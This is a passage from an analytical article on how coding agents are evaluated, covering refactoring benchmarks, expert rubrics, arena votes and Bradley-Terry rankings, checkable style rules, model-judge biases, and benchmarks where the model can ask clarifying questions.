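| Model | Refactoring | All task types, average run | All task types, solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 48.57% | 41.89% | 29.2% |
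| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 44.29% | 43.49% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Codex) | 42.38% | 37.38% | 24.3% |
| Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 35.58% | 34.93% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gemini CLI) | 33.81% | 25.23% | 13.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) | 32.21% | 31.63% | 14.4% |

Agents often left a restructuring half done. In another k6 task, Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to replace a two-step procedure with a single method and delete a method and two fields that were no longer needed. It added the new method but kept all the old code. The new method also failed to reuse a stored result, which made the tests fail. Without that bug, the tests might have passed, and only the rubric would have caught the leftover code.

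The gap between test and rubric results shows that agents frequently missed something an expert had listed as essential, but it doesn't mean that the refactorings were mostly poor. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of 15 must-have criteria, and the chances are independent, it meets all 15 only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). A low score can therefore come from one small omission per task.

The table also doesn't show which model is best at refactoring. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 102 of 210 runs and GPT-5.4 in 93, a difference of about 4 percentage points. That is within the 95% margin of error for Opus 4.7, which is about ±7 points if all the runs are independent and about ±12 if the three runs of each task always have the same outcome. The scores are from May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

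The last column shows how reliable the agents are. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, requiring success in all three runs cuts the scores of even the best set-ups by 30% to 50%. GPT-5.4's score falls from 43.49% to 29.2%, which means about a third of its successful runs were on tasks it failed at least once. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 8% of them in all three runs (0.4349³) rather than 29.2%, so most of the variation in its results was between tasks.

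Success rates also varied with the kind of refactoring. The four leading set-ups solved 57% to 67% of the tasks that only move code to a better place. Breaking up a large piece of code leaves more to decide, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 solved about half of those tasks, while older models solved about a third.

### A rubric for `f`

Here are two ways to refactor `f`. Version A uses a comprehension and names the constant:

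```python
MARKUP = 1.2

def f(a):
    return [x * MARKUP for x in a if x != None and x > 0]
```

Version B keeps the loop and the bare number:

```python
def f(a):
    """Return 1.2 times each value above zero, skipping None."""
    result = []
    for value in a:
        if value != None and value > 0:
            result.append(value * 1.2)
    return result
```

For any list, both versions return what the original returned. They keep `!= None`, so they still drop the shop's cancelled orders. Suppose an engineer writes this rubric, using the four types from *SWE Atlas*:

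| Criterion | Type | Must-have? | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads each entry directly, without an index | Maintainability | Yes | Met | Met |
| 2. Gives 1.2 a name | Maintainability | Yes | Met | Not met |
| 3. Builds the list with a comprehension | Maintainability | Yes | Met | Not met |
| 4. Leaves no unused variables | Cleanup | Yes | Met | Met |
| 5. Adds a docstring that describes the result | Documentation | No | Not met | Met |
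| 6. Changes the function's name or parameters | Negative | Yes | Absent | Absent |

Version A passes and version B fails. Another engineer might think that `MARKUP` is a guess and that the team's newer programmers read loops more easily. This engineer could replace criterion 2 with "gives 1.2 no name that the code doesn't support" and criterion 3 with "uses only syntax that a newcomer to Python can follow". Version B would then pass and version A would fail, even though the request and the programs are the same.

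A judge could apply either rubric almost without error. Each engineer had already decided what makes `f` readable when writing the criteria.

### Other ways to write and use criteria

Four other projects from 2026 make different choices. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's judgement and honesty as well as its code, on 60 tasks mostly from private production code. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) applies one list of criteria to all 129 of its tasks, which were rebuilt from recorded sessions between users and a coding agent. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) has one model write the rubric and another apply it without running any code. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 170 large refactorings without a rubric.

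| | Who writes the criteria | What decides a pass | How the grading was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas | Software engineers, for each task | All tests and every must-have criterion | 200 verdicts compared with people's |
| sudo L7 | Staff-level (very senior) engineers, for each task | Every criterion in the top two of four severity levels; test results are only evidence | 293 verdicts compared with engineers' |
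| Trace2Eval | Experts, once for all tasks, from reasons people gave for their preferences | No pass mark; a weighted score | Scores compared with people's |
| Repository-grounded rubrics | A language model, for each task | No pass mark; a weighted share of criteria met | Scores compared with test results, not with people |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | Nobody; experts write a full description of the task instead | All tests | Experts reviewed the descriptions and tests |

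#### Criteria about judgement

The rubrics for *sudo L7* contain 1,287 criteria, of which 374 are severe enough to fail an attempt. Of these, 54% have no functional-correctness tag. They can cover whether the agent checked its work, reported it truthfully or pointed out a risk that the user hadn't mentioned. In one task, a user asked for a way to split donations between charities. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the rubric gives credit for pointing this out and asking what the user needs.

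Criteria like these would be useful for `f`. An agent could leave `!= None` alone and warn the user that switching to `is not None` might bring back cancelled orders. A grader that saw only the final code would give no credit for the warning.

Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on *sudo L7*, passed 52.2% of its attempts in November 2026, and 13 of the 19 models passed at most 18.9%. These figures are weak evidence of how well models refactor, since only three of the 60 tasks are refactorings or migrations. They also don't show how often agents fail in everyday work, because the engineers built each task around a failure they had seen in a leading model.

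After the benchmark's launch, Heiner and colleagues reworded about half of the requests, mostly for tone. They also edited the rubrics and the grader's instructions, and changed the number of attempts per task. The scores changed, but nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the wording, so the comparison is not a useful test of prompt sensitivity on open-ended tasks.

#### One list for every task

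*Trace2Eval* draws its criteria from a study of why people preferred one result to another. Experts turned those reasons into 11 dimensions in three groups, weighted 50% for accuracy, 35% for code quality and 15% for user experience. A judge model scores each dimension 0, 1 or 2 instead of yes or no. Because the same dimensions apply to every task, they can't include a requirement specific to one task, such as using a comprehension in `f`. The judge, rather than the rubric's author, therefore has to decide whether a loop is good code.

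Shi and colleagues also turned the judge's criticisms into instructions and asked each model to revise its work. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points over 19 combinations of model and agent software. Repeating the original request instead, which was tested on five models, produced smaller gains. The feedback often identified plain defects, such as a website with no working interface. Some of the gain may also have come from telling models about preferences the request had left out. Because the same rubric supplied the feedback and graded the revision, the higher scores are weak evidence that the users would have been happier with the revised work.

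#### A share of the criteria

Gerek and colleagues give every criterion a weight from 1 to 3 and calculate

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If the five must-have criteria for `f` each have a weight of 3 and the docstring has a weight of 1, version A scores 15/16, or 0.94, and version B scores 10/16, or 0.63. Version B scores higher with these weights than under a pass-or-fail rule, but the unedited function also gets 6/16, or 0.38, for having no unused variables and keeping its name.

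Their results show a similar weakness in one group of criteria, which covers harmful side effects such as weakened tests or unnecessary changes to a public interface. An agent can avoid all of these without solving the problem. On its own, this group separated successful from failed bug fixes with an AUROC of only 0.583, compared with 0.760 to 0.773 for each of the other three groups.

#### Removing the ambiguity instead

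Shi and colleagues built *SWE-Bench ProMax* from real code changes whose descriptions could be as brief as "refactor auth module". Experts, with help from language models, replaced these descriptions with specifications meant to state every requirement. They also removed tests that enforced a particular implementation or checked something outside the task. The reference solutions change an average of 11.5 source files and 262 lines. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 41.2%.

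These tasks are hard mainly because of their size. Agents often changed the central files correctly but missed other places that needed the same change. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would interpret a vague request.

Relying on tests alone also limits which refactorings the benchmark can include. Its tests must pass only if the agent has applied the refactoring, so the original code has to fail them. Renaming `f` to `apply_markup` meets this condition because a test can call the new name, but replacing the loop with a comprehension doesn't, because the original code would pass the same behaviour tests.

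### How well graders agree with people

Model judges seem to apply specific criteria well. On the 200 verdicts in *SWE Atlas*, Opus 4.5 agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. All three exceed the 0.61 that annotators reached when they marked ambiguity in feature requests, probably because it is easier to see whether an agent deleted a particular method than whether a sentence is ambiguous.

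The comparison doesn't test whether the criteria are right. The judge's instructions in *SWE Atlas* tell it not to consider whether the behaviour in a criterion is desirable. People and models could all agree that version B has no comprehension and still disagree about whether it needs one.

Small grading errors also add up when one missed criterion fails a task. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a change meets, a flawless change graded on 15 must-have criteria fails about 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Negative criteria may cause more errors, because an example in the instructions begins "Does NOT introduce", yet the judge is supposed to answer "YES" if the agent did introduce the problem. The negative criteria in the published k6 task avoid this confusion by describing the mistake directly.

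In the *sudo L7* study, three candidate graders agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of 293 verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. That is less reassuring than it sounds:

- When all the model graders gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before making their own decision. This may have drawn the engineers towards the models and towards each other.
- The published comparison leaves out GPT-6 Sol, the model that grades the benchmark. Heiner and colleagues chose it after an internal comparison that also used human labels.
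- A task has about six criteria that can fail an attempt. If two engineers agree on each with 85% probability, independently, they agree on all six only 38% of the time. (They may still agree that the attempt fails, but for different reasons.)
- GPT-6 Astra agreed with the engineer on 86% of the verdicts but preferred the same attempt in only 9 of 15 pairs, while the second engineer did so in 14. Fifteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a grader can apparently match people on the criteria and differ on which result is better.

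In *Trace2Eval*, the judge agreed with people 93.0% of the time on whether a result deserved a score above zero, and people agreed with each other 92.9% of the time. Agreement would be high even by chance if nearly every result scored above zero. For example, two graders who each gave a positive score to 96% of results at random would agree about 92% of the time. Shi and colleagues also refined the judge's instructions over several rounds by studying its disagreements with human scores, which may have raised the agreement. They report that the judge matched people on some dimensions when choosing between scores of 0, 1 and 2, but still needs improvement.

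Gerek and colleagues compared their rubric scores with test results for 7,291 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The average AUROC within a task was 0.826. Some disagreements favour the rubric. In the Django task where the tests accept only "0-0-0", nine fixes that used the form's existing treatment of invalid dates scored 1.0, although all nine failed the tests. Other disagreements arose because the judge did not run the code. One patch to Astropy, an astronomy library, scored 0.943 despite a malformed line that stopped the program from loading. The judge was also inconsistent at times. Four patches made the same effective change to a Django setting and no other changes, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

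Some of the organisations behind these studies have an interest in the results. *SWE Atlas* comes from Scale AI, *sudo L7* from Surge AI and the repository-grounded method from Faros AI. Scale AI and Surge AI recruit engineers to write rubrics, and Surge AI has also used expert rubrics to train models. Both therefore have a reason to argue that tests are not enough. Faros AI proposes its method mainly for comparing agents on a team's own code, and would presumably gain if teams could do that without running tests. *Trace2Eval* comes from a university and independent researchers, and *SWE-Bench ProMax* from several universities and Douyin Group, a technology company.

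This makes independent checks more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. Scale AI has released its tasks, grading software and judge instructions, and Faros AI has released its rubrics and verdicts. People can request access to Surge AI's tasks, but the company keeps its rubrics private to protect the benchmark, so outsiders will find it harder to check whether the *sudo L7* criteria are reasonable.

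### When a rubric fixes one interpretation

The main objection to rubrics is that they hide ambiguity. The request to refactor `f` left open whether to use a loop or a comprehension, and the rubric's author chose one. The benchmark then reports version B as a failure, and its users can't see that another engineer's rubric would have failed version A instead.

*SWE Atlas* partly addresses this by having other experts review the criteria. Three of them check each task independently, and Raghavendra and colleagues remove any criterion that at least two consider invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. If a share q of engineers would object to a criterion, the chance that it is removed is

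3q²(1 − q) + q³

If 80% of engineers would object to a criterion (q = 0.8), the review catches it about 90% of the time. If only 30% would object (q = 0.3), the review catches it 22% of the time. For example, if three engineers in ten think it too prescriptive to require a comprehension, that criterion will usually survive, and an agent that writes for those engineers will fail it. The review therefore replaces one author's taste with something closer to the majority's, which may still be wrong for a team with different habits.

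Another approach is to write criteria that any good design can meet. In *SWE Atlas*, the judge treats anything after "such as" as an example rather than a requirement, so an agent may choose a different location for a shared package. *sudo L7* gives an invented example of a criterion about webhooks, which are automatic messages between systems. An agent can meet it with any design that prevents the loss of a failed message, or even by warning that the requested design could lose one. Gerek and colleagues tell their rubric-writing model not to require a particular function name, location or method unless the task does.

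That instruction only partly worked. The developers' own fixes scored an average of 0.814, and only 59 of 500 met every criterion. Some of the missed criteria may have covered optional extras or identified real faults in the fix, and the judge may have misread others. But among fixes that passed the tests, those written like the developer's scored higher, especially on criteria about which parts of the code to change. This suggests that some criteria still favoured one design, even though the model that wrote them hadn't seen the developer's fix.

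Neutral criteria also give an evaluator less information. To treat both versions of `f` fairly, the engineer could drop criteria 2 and 3. Versions A and B would then pass, but so would a rewrite that removed the index and kept the name `r`. The engineer could add a neutral criterion such as "a reader can see at once which values the function keeps", but to apply it the judge would have to give the same subjective opinion that the rubric was meant to replace with specific checks.

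The remaining option is to use several rubrics for each task. Gerek and colleagues had their model write three independent rubrics for each of 100 tasks. Scores for the same patch differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. The standard deviation was 0.081 between rubrics and 0.020 when the judge applied one rubric repeatedly, so the choice of rubric affected scores about four times as much as randomness in the judging. Conclusions over many tasks were more stable, with an average AUROC between 0.818 and 0.842 for the three sets of rubrics.

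Averaging over several rubrics can reduce this variation. The spread falls with the square root of the number of rubrics, so three would reduce it from 0.081 to about 0.047, and reaching 0.020 would take about 16. At the reported median cost of $0.25 per rubric, 16 would cost about $4 per task, plus half a cent each time a judge applied one to a patch. Averaging would not remove a preference that all the rubrics share. If the model's rubrics always favour comprehensions, for example, version B will lose points every time.

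For an open-ended request, the variation in scores between rubrics may be more useful than the average score. Suppose several engineers independently write rubrics for `f`. If version A passes half the rubrics and version B passes the other half, both average 50% and look equally mediocre. Reporting the results for each rubric would show that each version suits some readers, and that the request didn't specify which readers the code was for.

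## Scoring by human preference, checkable style rules and model judges

A rubric requires an expert to decide in advance what makes a result good. An evaluator can avoid this by showing people two results and asking which they prefer. It is cheaper to replace the people with a program that checks fixed style rules or a model that picks the better result. The meaning of "readable" then depends on who votes, who wrote the rules, or what the model learned in training.

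### From votes to a ranking

To turn pairwise votes into a ranking, evaluators mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Suppose voters prefer model X to model Y 75% of the time and Y to model Z 60% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the strengths differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The formula then predicts odds of 4.5 to 1 for X against Z, or about 82%, even if nobody has compared those two. Real votes are rarely this consistent, so a program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely.

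Leaderboards often convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess, where odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a lead of 400 points. X would lead Y by 191 points, and Y would lead Z by 70.

### What coding arenas record

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where two anonymous models answer the same request and the site runs both programs. Voters can read the code, edit it and try out the resulting game or web page. They vote for one of the two results, "tie" or "both bad", and can also vote separately on qualities such as correctness, efficiency and maintainability. Over five months in 2025, the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models. Zhuo and colleagues ranked the models using 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and ran code.

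A voter who compares two correct rewrites of `f` still has to read the code, the difficult task the site was meant to make easier. Refactoring was not among the six main topics of the requests, which ranged from web design to algorithms.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes inside VS Code, a widely used code editor. Its extension shows two suggested completions in random order. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignores both. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

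These programmers had a stake in the choice because the code went into their own files. But the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions, so even counting two suggestions per pair, only about one pair in 190 led to a vote. The median voter took seven seconds, which is long enough to notice an ugly name but probably too short to realise that `is not None` would bring back the shop's cancelled orders.

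The Copilot Arena ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the coding ranking of Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a general site for comparing chat models, but 0.10 or lower with each of three fixed benchmarks. Each comparison included at most ten models, and with so few, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would typically be about 0.33 above or below zero by chance. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that votes measure something the benchmarks don't.

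Small differences between models also take many votes to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a near-tie rate of 41% for BigCodeArena, compared with 17.6% for Chatbot Arena, even though BigCodeArena's voters could run the code. Estimating a win rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 100 votes, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 2,400. BigCodeArena has an average of 105 votes for each pair of models. A Bradley-Terry model can give more precise estimates from the same votes by combining evidence across pairs, but only if the models' strengths lie on a single scale.

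### One ranking for users who want different things

Suppose model X always rewrites `f` as a comprehension, model Y always keeps the loop, and 60 of 100 voters prefer X. Perhaps 60 voters always want comprehensions and 40 always want loops, or perhaps nobody cares much and each voter would pick X six times out of ten. Bradley-Terry gives X the same lead of 70 Elo points in both cases. In the first case, the 40 voters who want loops would be better off with Y, even though X ranks higher.

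With three models, the ranking can hide even more. Let model Z always extract a helper function, and suppose the voters form three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X (comprehension) | Y (loop) | Z (helper) |
| 2 | Y (loop) | Z (helper) | X (comprehension) |
| 3 | Z (helper) | X (comprehension) | Y (loop) |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two times out of three. The best-fitting strengths are all equal, so the leaderboard shows a three-way tie, even though every voter has a clear favourite.

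An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by collecting repeated votes from the same people on similar choices. Copilot Arena records an anonymous identifier for each user, but the average user cast only seven votes, too few to cover the 45 possible pairs of its ten models.

Chi and colleagues found that preferences depend on the task. Between front-end and back-end work on the one hand and algorithm problems on the other, the win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points for 14 of the 45 pairs of models. Between Python and other languages, it changed that much for only 3 pairs. Some of these changes may be chance, since dividing the votes into smaller groups makes the win rates noisier. Still, the highest-ranked coding model may not be the best one for refactoring. The comparison doesn't show how much programmers disagree when they have the same task.

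### Style rules that a program can check

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025 as Vibe Checker, replaces voters with automatic checks. Its VeriCode list contains 30 style instructions for Python code, each with a program that returns pass or fail. The researchers started with the more than 800 rules in Astral's linter, merged those that overlapped and added some about text outside the code. They then removed any instruction that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without solving fewer tasks. The list therefore favours rules that models tend to break.

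| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding style | 9 | No line longer than 79 characters |
| Logic | 9 | At most two branches in each function |
| Documentation | 6 | Docstrings in a named format, such as Google's |
| Error handling | 4 | `OSError` instead of its older names |
| Libraries | 2 | The `pathlib` library for file operations |

To add instructions to an existing benchmark task, a script shuffles the list and Claude 4 Opus goes through it once. It keeps each instruction that is relevant to the task and compatible with those already kept, then fills in details such as the maximum line length. Zhong and colleagues added five instructions to each of 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and kept the original unit tests. Models either received all the instructions in one prompt or first solved the original task and then received the instructions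 one at a time.

They tested 31 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though only 24 returned enough complete answers on LiveCodeBench to count. The instructions concern style rather than behaviour, but they still made programs fail more tests. The measure is functional regression:

regression = (S₀ − Sₖ) / S₀

where S₀ is pass@1 on the original task and Sₖ is pass@1 with k added instructions. With five instructions on BigCodeBench, the average regression was 5.76% in one prompt and 9.31% when the instructions came one at a time. Claude 4 Opus was an exception, since its pass@1 rose by about 2% with all five in one prompt.

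Some of the failures may come from the tests, since Zhong and colleagues warn that the `pathlib` instruction can break tests that replace Python's `open` function with a stand-in. But library instructions made up only 2.2% of those added to BigCodeBench, so this can't explain much of the average. Anyone who asks a model to tidy working code should therefore rerun the tests, even if the request is purely about style.

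Claude 4 Opus followed 85.6% of individual instructions on BigCodeBench, but followed all five on only 46.75% of tasks. That was the best result with a single prompt, and close to the 46% expected if mistakes were independent (0.856⁵). Even though the instructions were in random order, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the first one more often (79.8%) than the second (74.0%), so position also mattered.

In *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2, a newer model, followed every instruction in 85.7% of the prompts on one benchmark of coding instructions and 66.7% on another. These benchmarks use different instructions from VeriCode, so the figures don't show how much models have improved.

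### Whether the rules predict preferences

Zhong and colleagues compared their results with the models' ratings in LMArena's coding section, which has more than 800,000 votes. They combined pass@1 on the original tasks with the rate at which models followed a single added instruction:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × pass@1

On BigCodeBench, the Pearson correlation with the ratings was highest at α = 0.4, and the rank correlation was highest at α = 0.7. The values were similar on LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, the rank correlation with the ratings was more than 0.1 higher for instruction following alone than for pass@1 alone. On LiveCodeBench's contest problems, pass@1 was the better predictor.

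The advantage of the combined score is partly built in. Setting α to 0 gives pass@1 and setting it to 1 gives instruction following, so the best α can never do worse than either. Zhong and colleagues also chose α using the same models whose ratings they were predicting. A stronger test would be to choose α using some models and predict the ratings of others.

The best α also depends on how widely each score varies between models, so α = 0.4 does not mean that style accounts for 40% of people's preferences. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5, and stronger models tend to do better at most things, including following formatting rules, so the correlation is weak evidence that voters cared about the style rules themselves. It is still useful for predicting ratings.

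### What the rules leave out

A program can check that lines stay under 80 characters, but not that code is readable. The original `f` has short lines and only two branches, so a model could satisfy limits on both by returning it unchanged. Huang and colleagues' rules include a template for the length of variable names. If it required names longer than five characters, a model could comply by changing `r` to `rrrrrr`. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't capture maintainability or the elegance of an algorithm.

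Tests based on checkable style rules give the model a specific instruction to follow, such as "use at most two branches". When a user asks a model to "refactor this for readability", it has to work out what the user would like. Success at following the rules is therefore limited evidence that a model can handle the open request.

Style-rule checks suit a team that already has a written style guide, since they take little compute and produce the same result every time. An evaluator could also leave the rules out of the prompt and run the checks on the model's answers to measure how closely the model's default style matches the team's guide.

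### How model judges differ from developers

A model judge, unlike a linter, can accept an instruction such as "choose the more readable version". Model judges agreed closely with people on the specific criteria in *SWE Atlas*, but they are much worse at predicting which of two results a developer preferred.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on about 500 pairs each of code completions from Copilot Arena, chat answers from LMArena and code edits from EDIT-Bench. In EDIT-Bench, developers select some code, describe a change and choose between two models' versions. Edits are the closest of the three to refactoring. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order.

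| Agreement with the developer's choice | Completions | Edits | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, counting only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Majority of human annotators, on 30 pairs | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Even the best judges scored only 6 to 18 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Those figures also exclude every pair on which the judge gave inconsistent verdicts, and these were probably the harder ones.

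The human annotators are the more useful comparison. They matched the developer's choice on 20 of 30 edit pairs, or 67%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A perfect score therefore seems unrealistic, and a judge's low score on edits partly reflects disagreement among people.

Mittal and colleagues then examined why developers and judges made their choices. For each source, GPT-4o described differences between the two results in a sample of pairs, and three engineers explained their preferences on 30 pairs. A model merged these descriptions into ten criteria, such as "explicitness and clarity". GPT-5.1 then marked whether one result in each pair met each criterion better than the other, and if so, which. A logistic regression estimated how much an advantage on each criterion raised the odds that developers, or a particular judge, would choose a result.

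A judge's bias is its coefficient minus the developers' coefficient. GPT-5's bias on clarity in completions was −0.5. If clearer code tripled the odds that developers chose a completion, it would multiply the odds that GPT-5 chose it by only about 1.8 (3 × e^−0.5).

The main biases that Mittal and colleagues report are:

| Source | More weight than developers gave | Less weight than developers gave |
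|---|---|---|
| Completions | Functional and logical alignment | Explicitness and clarity |
| Edits | – | Explicitness and clarity |
| Chat answers | Code explanation | Detail specific to the user's field |

If judges undervalue clarity, they are poorly suited to grading refactoring for readability. The evidence that they do is fairly good for completions but weak for edits. Thirteen judges and ten criteria give 130 comparisons per source, of which about 6 or 7 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The actual counts were 6 for edits, 16 for completions and 13 for chat answers. In one of the 6 for edits, Skywork Critic, a model trained to judge, gave clarity more weight than developers did, not less.

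For code completions, Mittal and colleagues kept only the cases where the developer accepted the second suggestion, since some people may accept the first without reading the second. The remaining developers are more likely to have chosen carefully, but they may not be typical users.

### Order, length and running the code

The order of the answers had a large effect on the judges' verdicts, even though the judges were instructed to ignore order and length. Overall accuracy appears to count a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the developer's preferred result in both orders. On edits, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 40.8%, while its accuracy among stable verdicts was 53.4%. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that about 76% of its verdicts were stable, so roughly a quarter changed with the order or were unusable. For Atla Selene 1, another model trained to judge, the same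 calculation suggests that about 64% of verdicts on chat answers changed or were unusable.

Reward models score each result separately, so the order of the results can't affect the scores. The two reward models in the comparison still did no better than guessing on edits, at 45.8% and 47.0%.

There is less evidence about length. In chat answers, model judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while people preferred shorter ones. This finding is about the text around the code, so it doesn't establish that judges prefer longer programs.

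Length and formatting seem to affect human votes too. LMArena publishes a second set of ratings that adjusts for such features. In the September 2025 coding ratings that Zhong and colleagues list, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 4 Opus by 38 points without the adjustment (1468 to 1430) and trailed by 11 points with it (1470 to 1481). The adjustment makes sense for chat answers, where formatting can distract from the content. It is harder to apply to a rewrite of `f`, because a docstring makes the code longer but may also be why a reader prefers it.

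Model judges often improve when they are given the results of running the code. Zhuo and colleagues asked models to predict BigCodeArena votes as a win for either side or a tie. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8% when it received execution results, including screenshots, but the accuracy of InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Execution results don't help a judge choose between two correct rewrites of `f`, because both return the same output.

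### Keeping disagreement as data

Suppose ten programmers compare the two refactorings from the previous section, and six choose version A (the comprehension) while four choose version B (the loop). Most datasets would record that A won. A judge that always chooses A then scores 100% against the majority label, although it disagrees with four of the ten people.

An evaluator can instead keep all ten votes and ask the judge for a probability. One suitable score is the average squared difference between the prediction and each vote, with a vote for A counted as 1 and a vote for B as 0. Lower is better:

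- Predicting A with certainty: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40
- Predicting a 60% chance of A: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The second judge scores better because it predicted how the ten people's votes split. A judge that must name one winner can match at most six of those votes.

A 6/4 split among programmers can come from strong preferences or from near-indifference. To find out which, the evaluator can show them both versions again later, in the opposite order. If nearly everyone picks the same version again, the programmers have different tastes. If many change their minds, they probably find the versions about equally good.

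It also helps to record who voted and why. An evaluator can then fit a separate Bradley-Terry model for each group of readers, such as people who write Python daily and people who mostly use another language. A language model that ranks second overall might rank first for one group. The groups have to be large, and choosing them after seeing the votes makes it easy to mistake chance differences for real ones.

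## Evaluations in which the model can ask what is meant

The evaluations described so far mostly give a model one request and judge the result, so the model has to guess whatever the request leaves out. A colleague who received "refactor this for readability" might first ask whether other code calls `f`. Some newer benchmarks let the model ask such questions. Their builders usually take a clear task, remove some of its information and give the full version to a simulated user, which is a script or language model that answers questions. They then score the questions, the final program or both. The model has to detect for itself that something is missing, whereas in the dialogues of Mu and colleagues and of Richter and Papadakis, disagreement between sampled programs triggered a question.

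### Scoring the questions

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, started with 750 clear programming problems, 150 from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o rewrote each problem in three ways, which gave 2,250 test cases:

- *Missing goal*: a request to add up the even numbers in a list becomes a request to "process" the list.
- *Missing premises*: a request for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string becomes a request for any palindrome that uses the string.
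- *Ambiguous terminology*: "sort" becomes "organize".

Three senior engineers reviewed the results and discarded or rewrote about 12% of them. The simulated user is a script with a lookup table. If a question matches a listed phrase such as "sort order", the script returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns an instruction to follow standard best practices. The dialogue ends when the model writes code or after five turns.

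The main measures are:

- *Key question coverage*: the share of the user's hidden intentions that the model's questions address.
- *Premise identification rate*: the share of missing technical details that the model asks about in its first reply.
- *Missing premises recall*: the share of those details that the model has recovered by the end of the dialogue.
- *Average turns to clarify*: the average turn in which the model recovered a detail, counting only the details it recovered.

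Average turns to clarify can reward a model for giving up early. Suppose the missing details for `f` are whether its name may change and whether the team prefers loops. A model that asks about the name in turn 1 and then writes code has an average of 1. A model that also asks about loops in turn 3 has an average of 2, which looks worse although it learned more. Li and colleagues therefore define a combined score, efficiency-adjusted recall:

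EAR = (1 / number of missing details) × Σ 1 / log₂(t + 1)

The sum is over the details the model recovered, and t is the turn in which it recovered each one. The first model scores 0.5 and the second scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

These are the results for four of the eleven systems:

| Model | Key question coverage, first reply | Key question coverage, whole dialogue | Missing premises recall | Average turns |
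|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 0.867 | 0.529 | 0.951 | 1.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.847 | 0.754 | 0.930 | 1.900 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.855 | 0.544 | 0.643 | 2.396 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 0.817 | 0.427 | 0.385 | 1.602 |

GPT5-Coder recovered nearly all the missing details in few turns, partly by asking several questions in one message. None of the measures includes the extra effort of reading and answering a long list of questions.

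All eleven systems had lower key question coverage over the whole dialogue than in the first reply. This is odd, because the whole dialogue includes the first reply, and further questions can't reduce coverage. Either the models gave different first replies in the two settings or the scoring differed. Li and colleagues conclude that asking a good first question and managing a dialogue are separate skills, but these figures only weakly support that.

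GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the clarified problems and 8.94% of the ambiguous ones. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can infer "add up the even numbers" from "process the list". Li and colleagues call ambiguous terminology the hardest type, with 6.71% solved, compared with 9.76% for missing goals and 10.37% for missing premises. These percentages match 11, 16 and 17 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the types differ by at most six problems.

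*ClarEval* also can't detect unnecessary questions well. Every task is ambiguous and the instructions tell the model to ask when something is unclear, so a model that asked about every task would lose nothing.

### Repository work and long tasks

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, included clear tasks as a control. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, then gave coding agents either the full or the short version at random. An agent should ask about the short reports and leave the user alone otherwise. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions:

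| Model | Encouragement | Asked about a full report | Failed to ask about a short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
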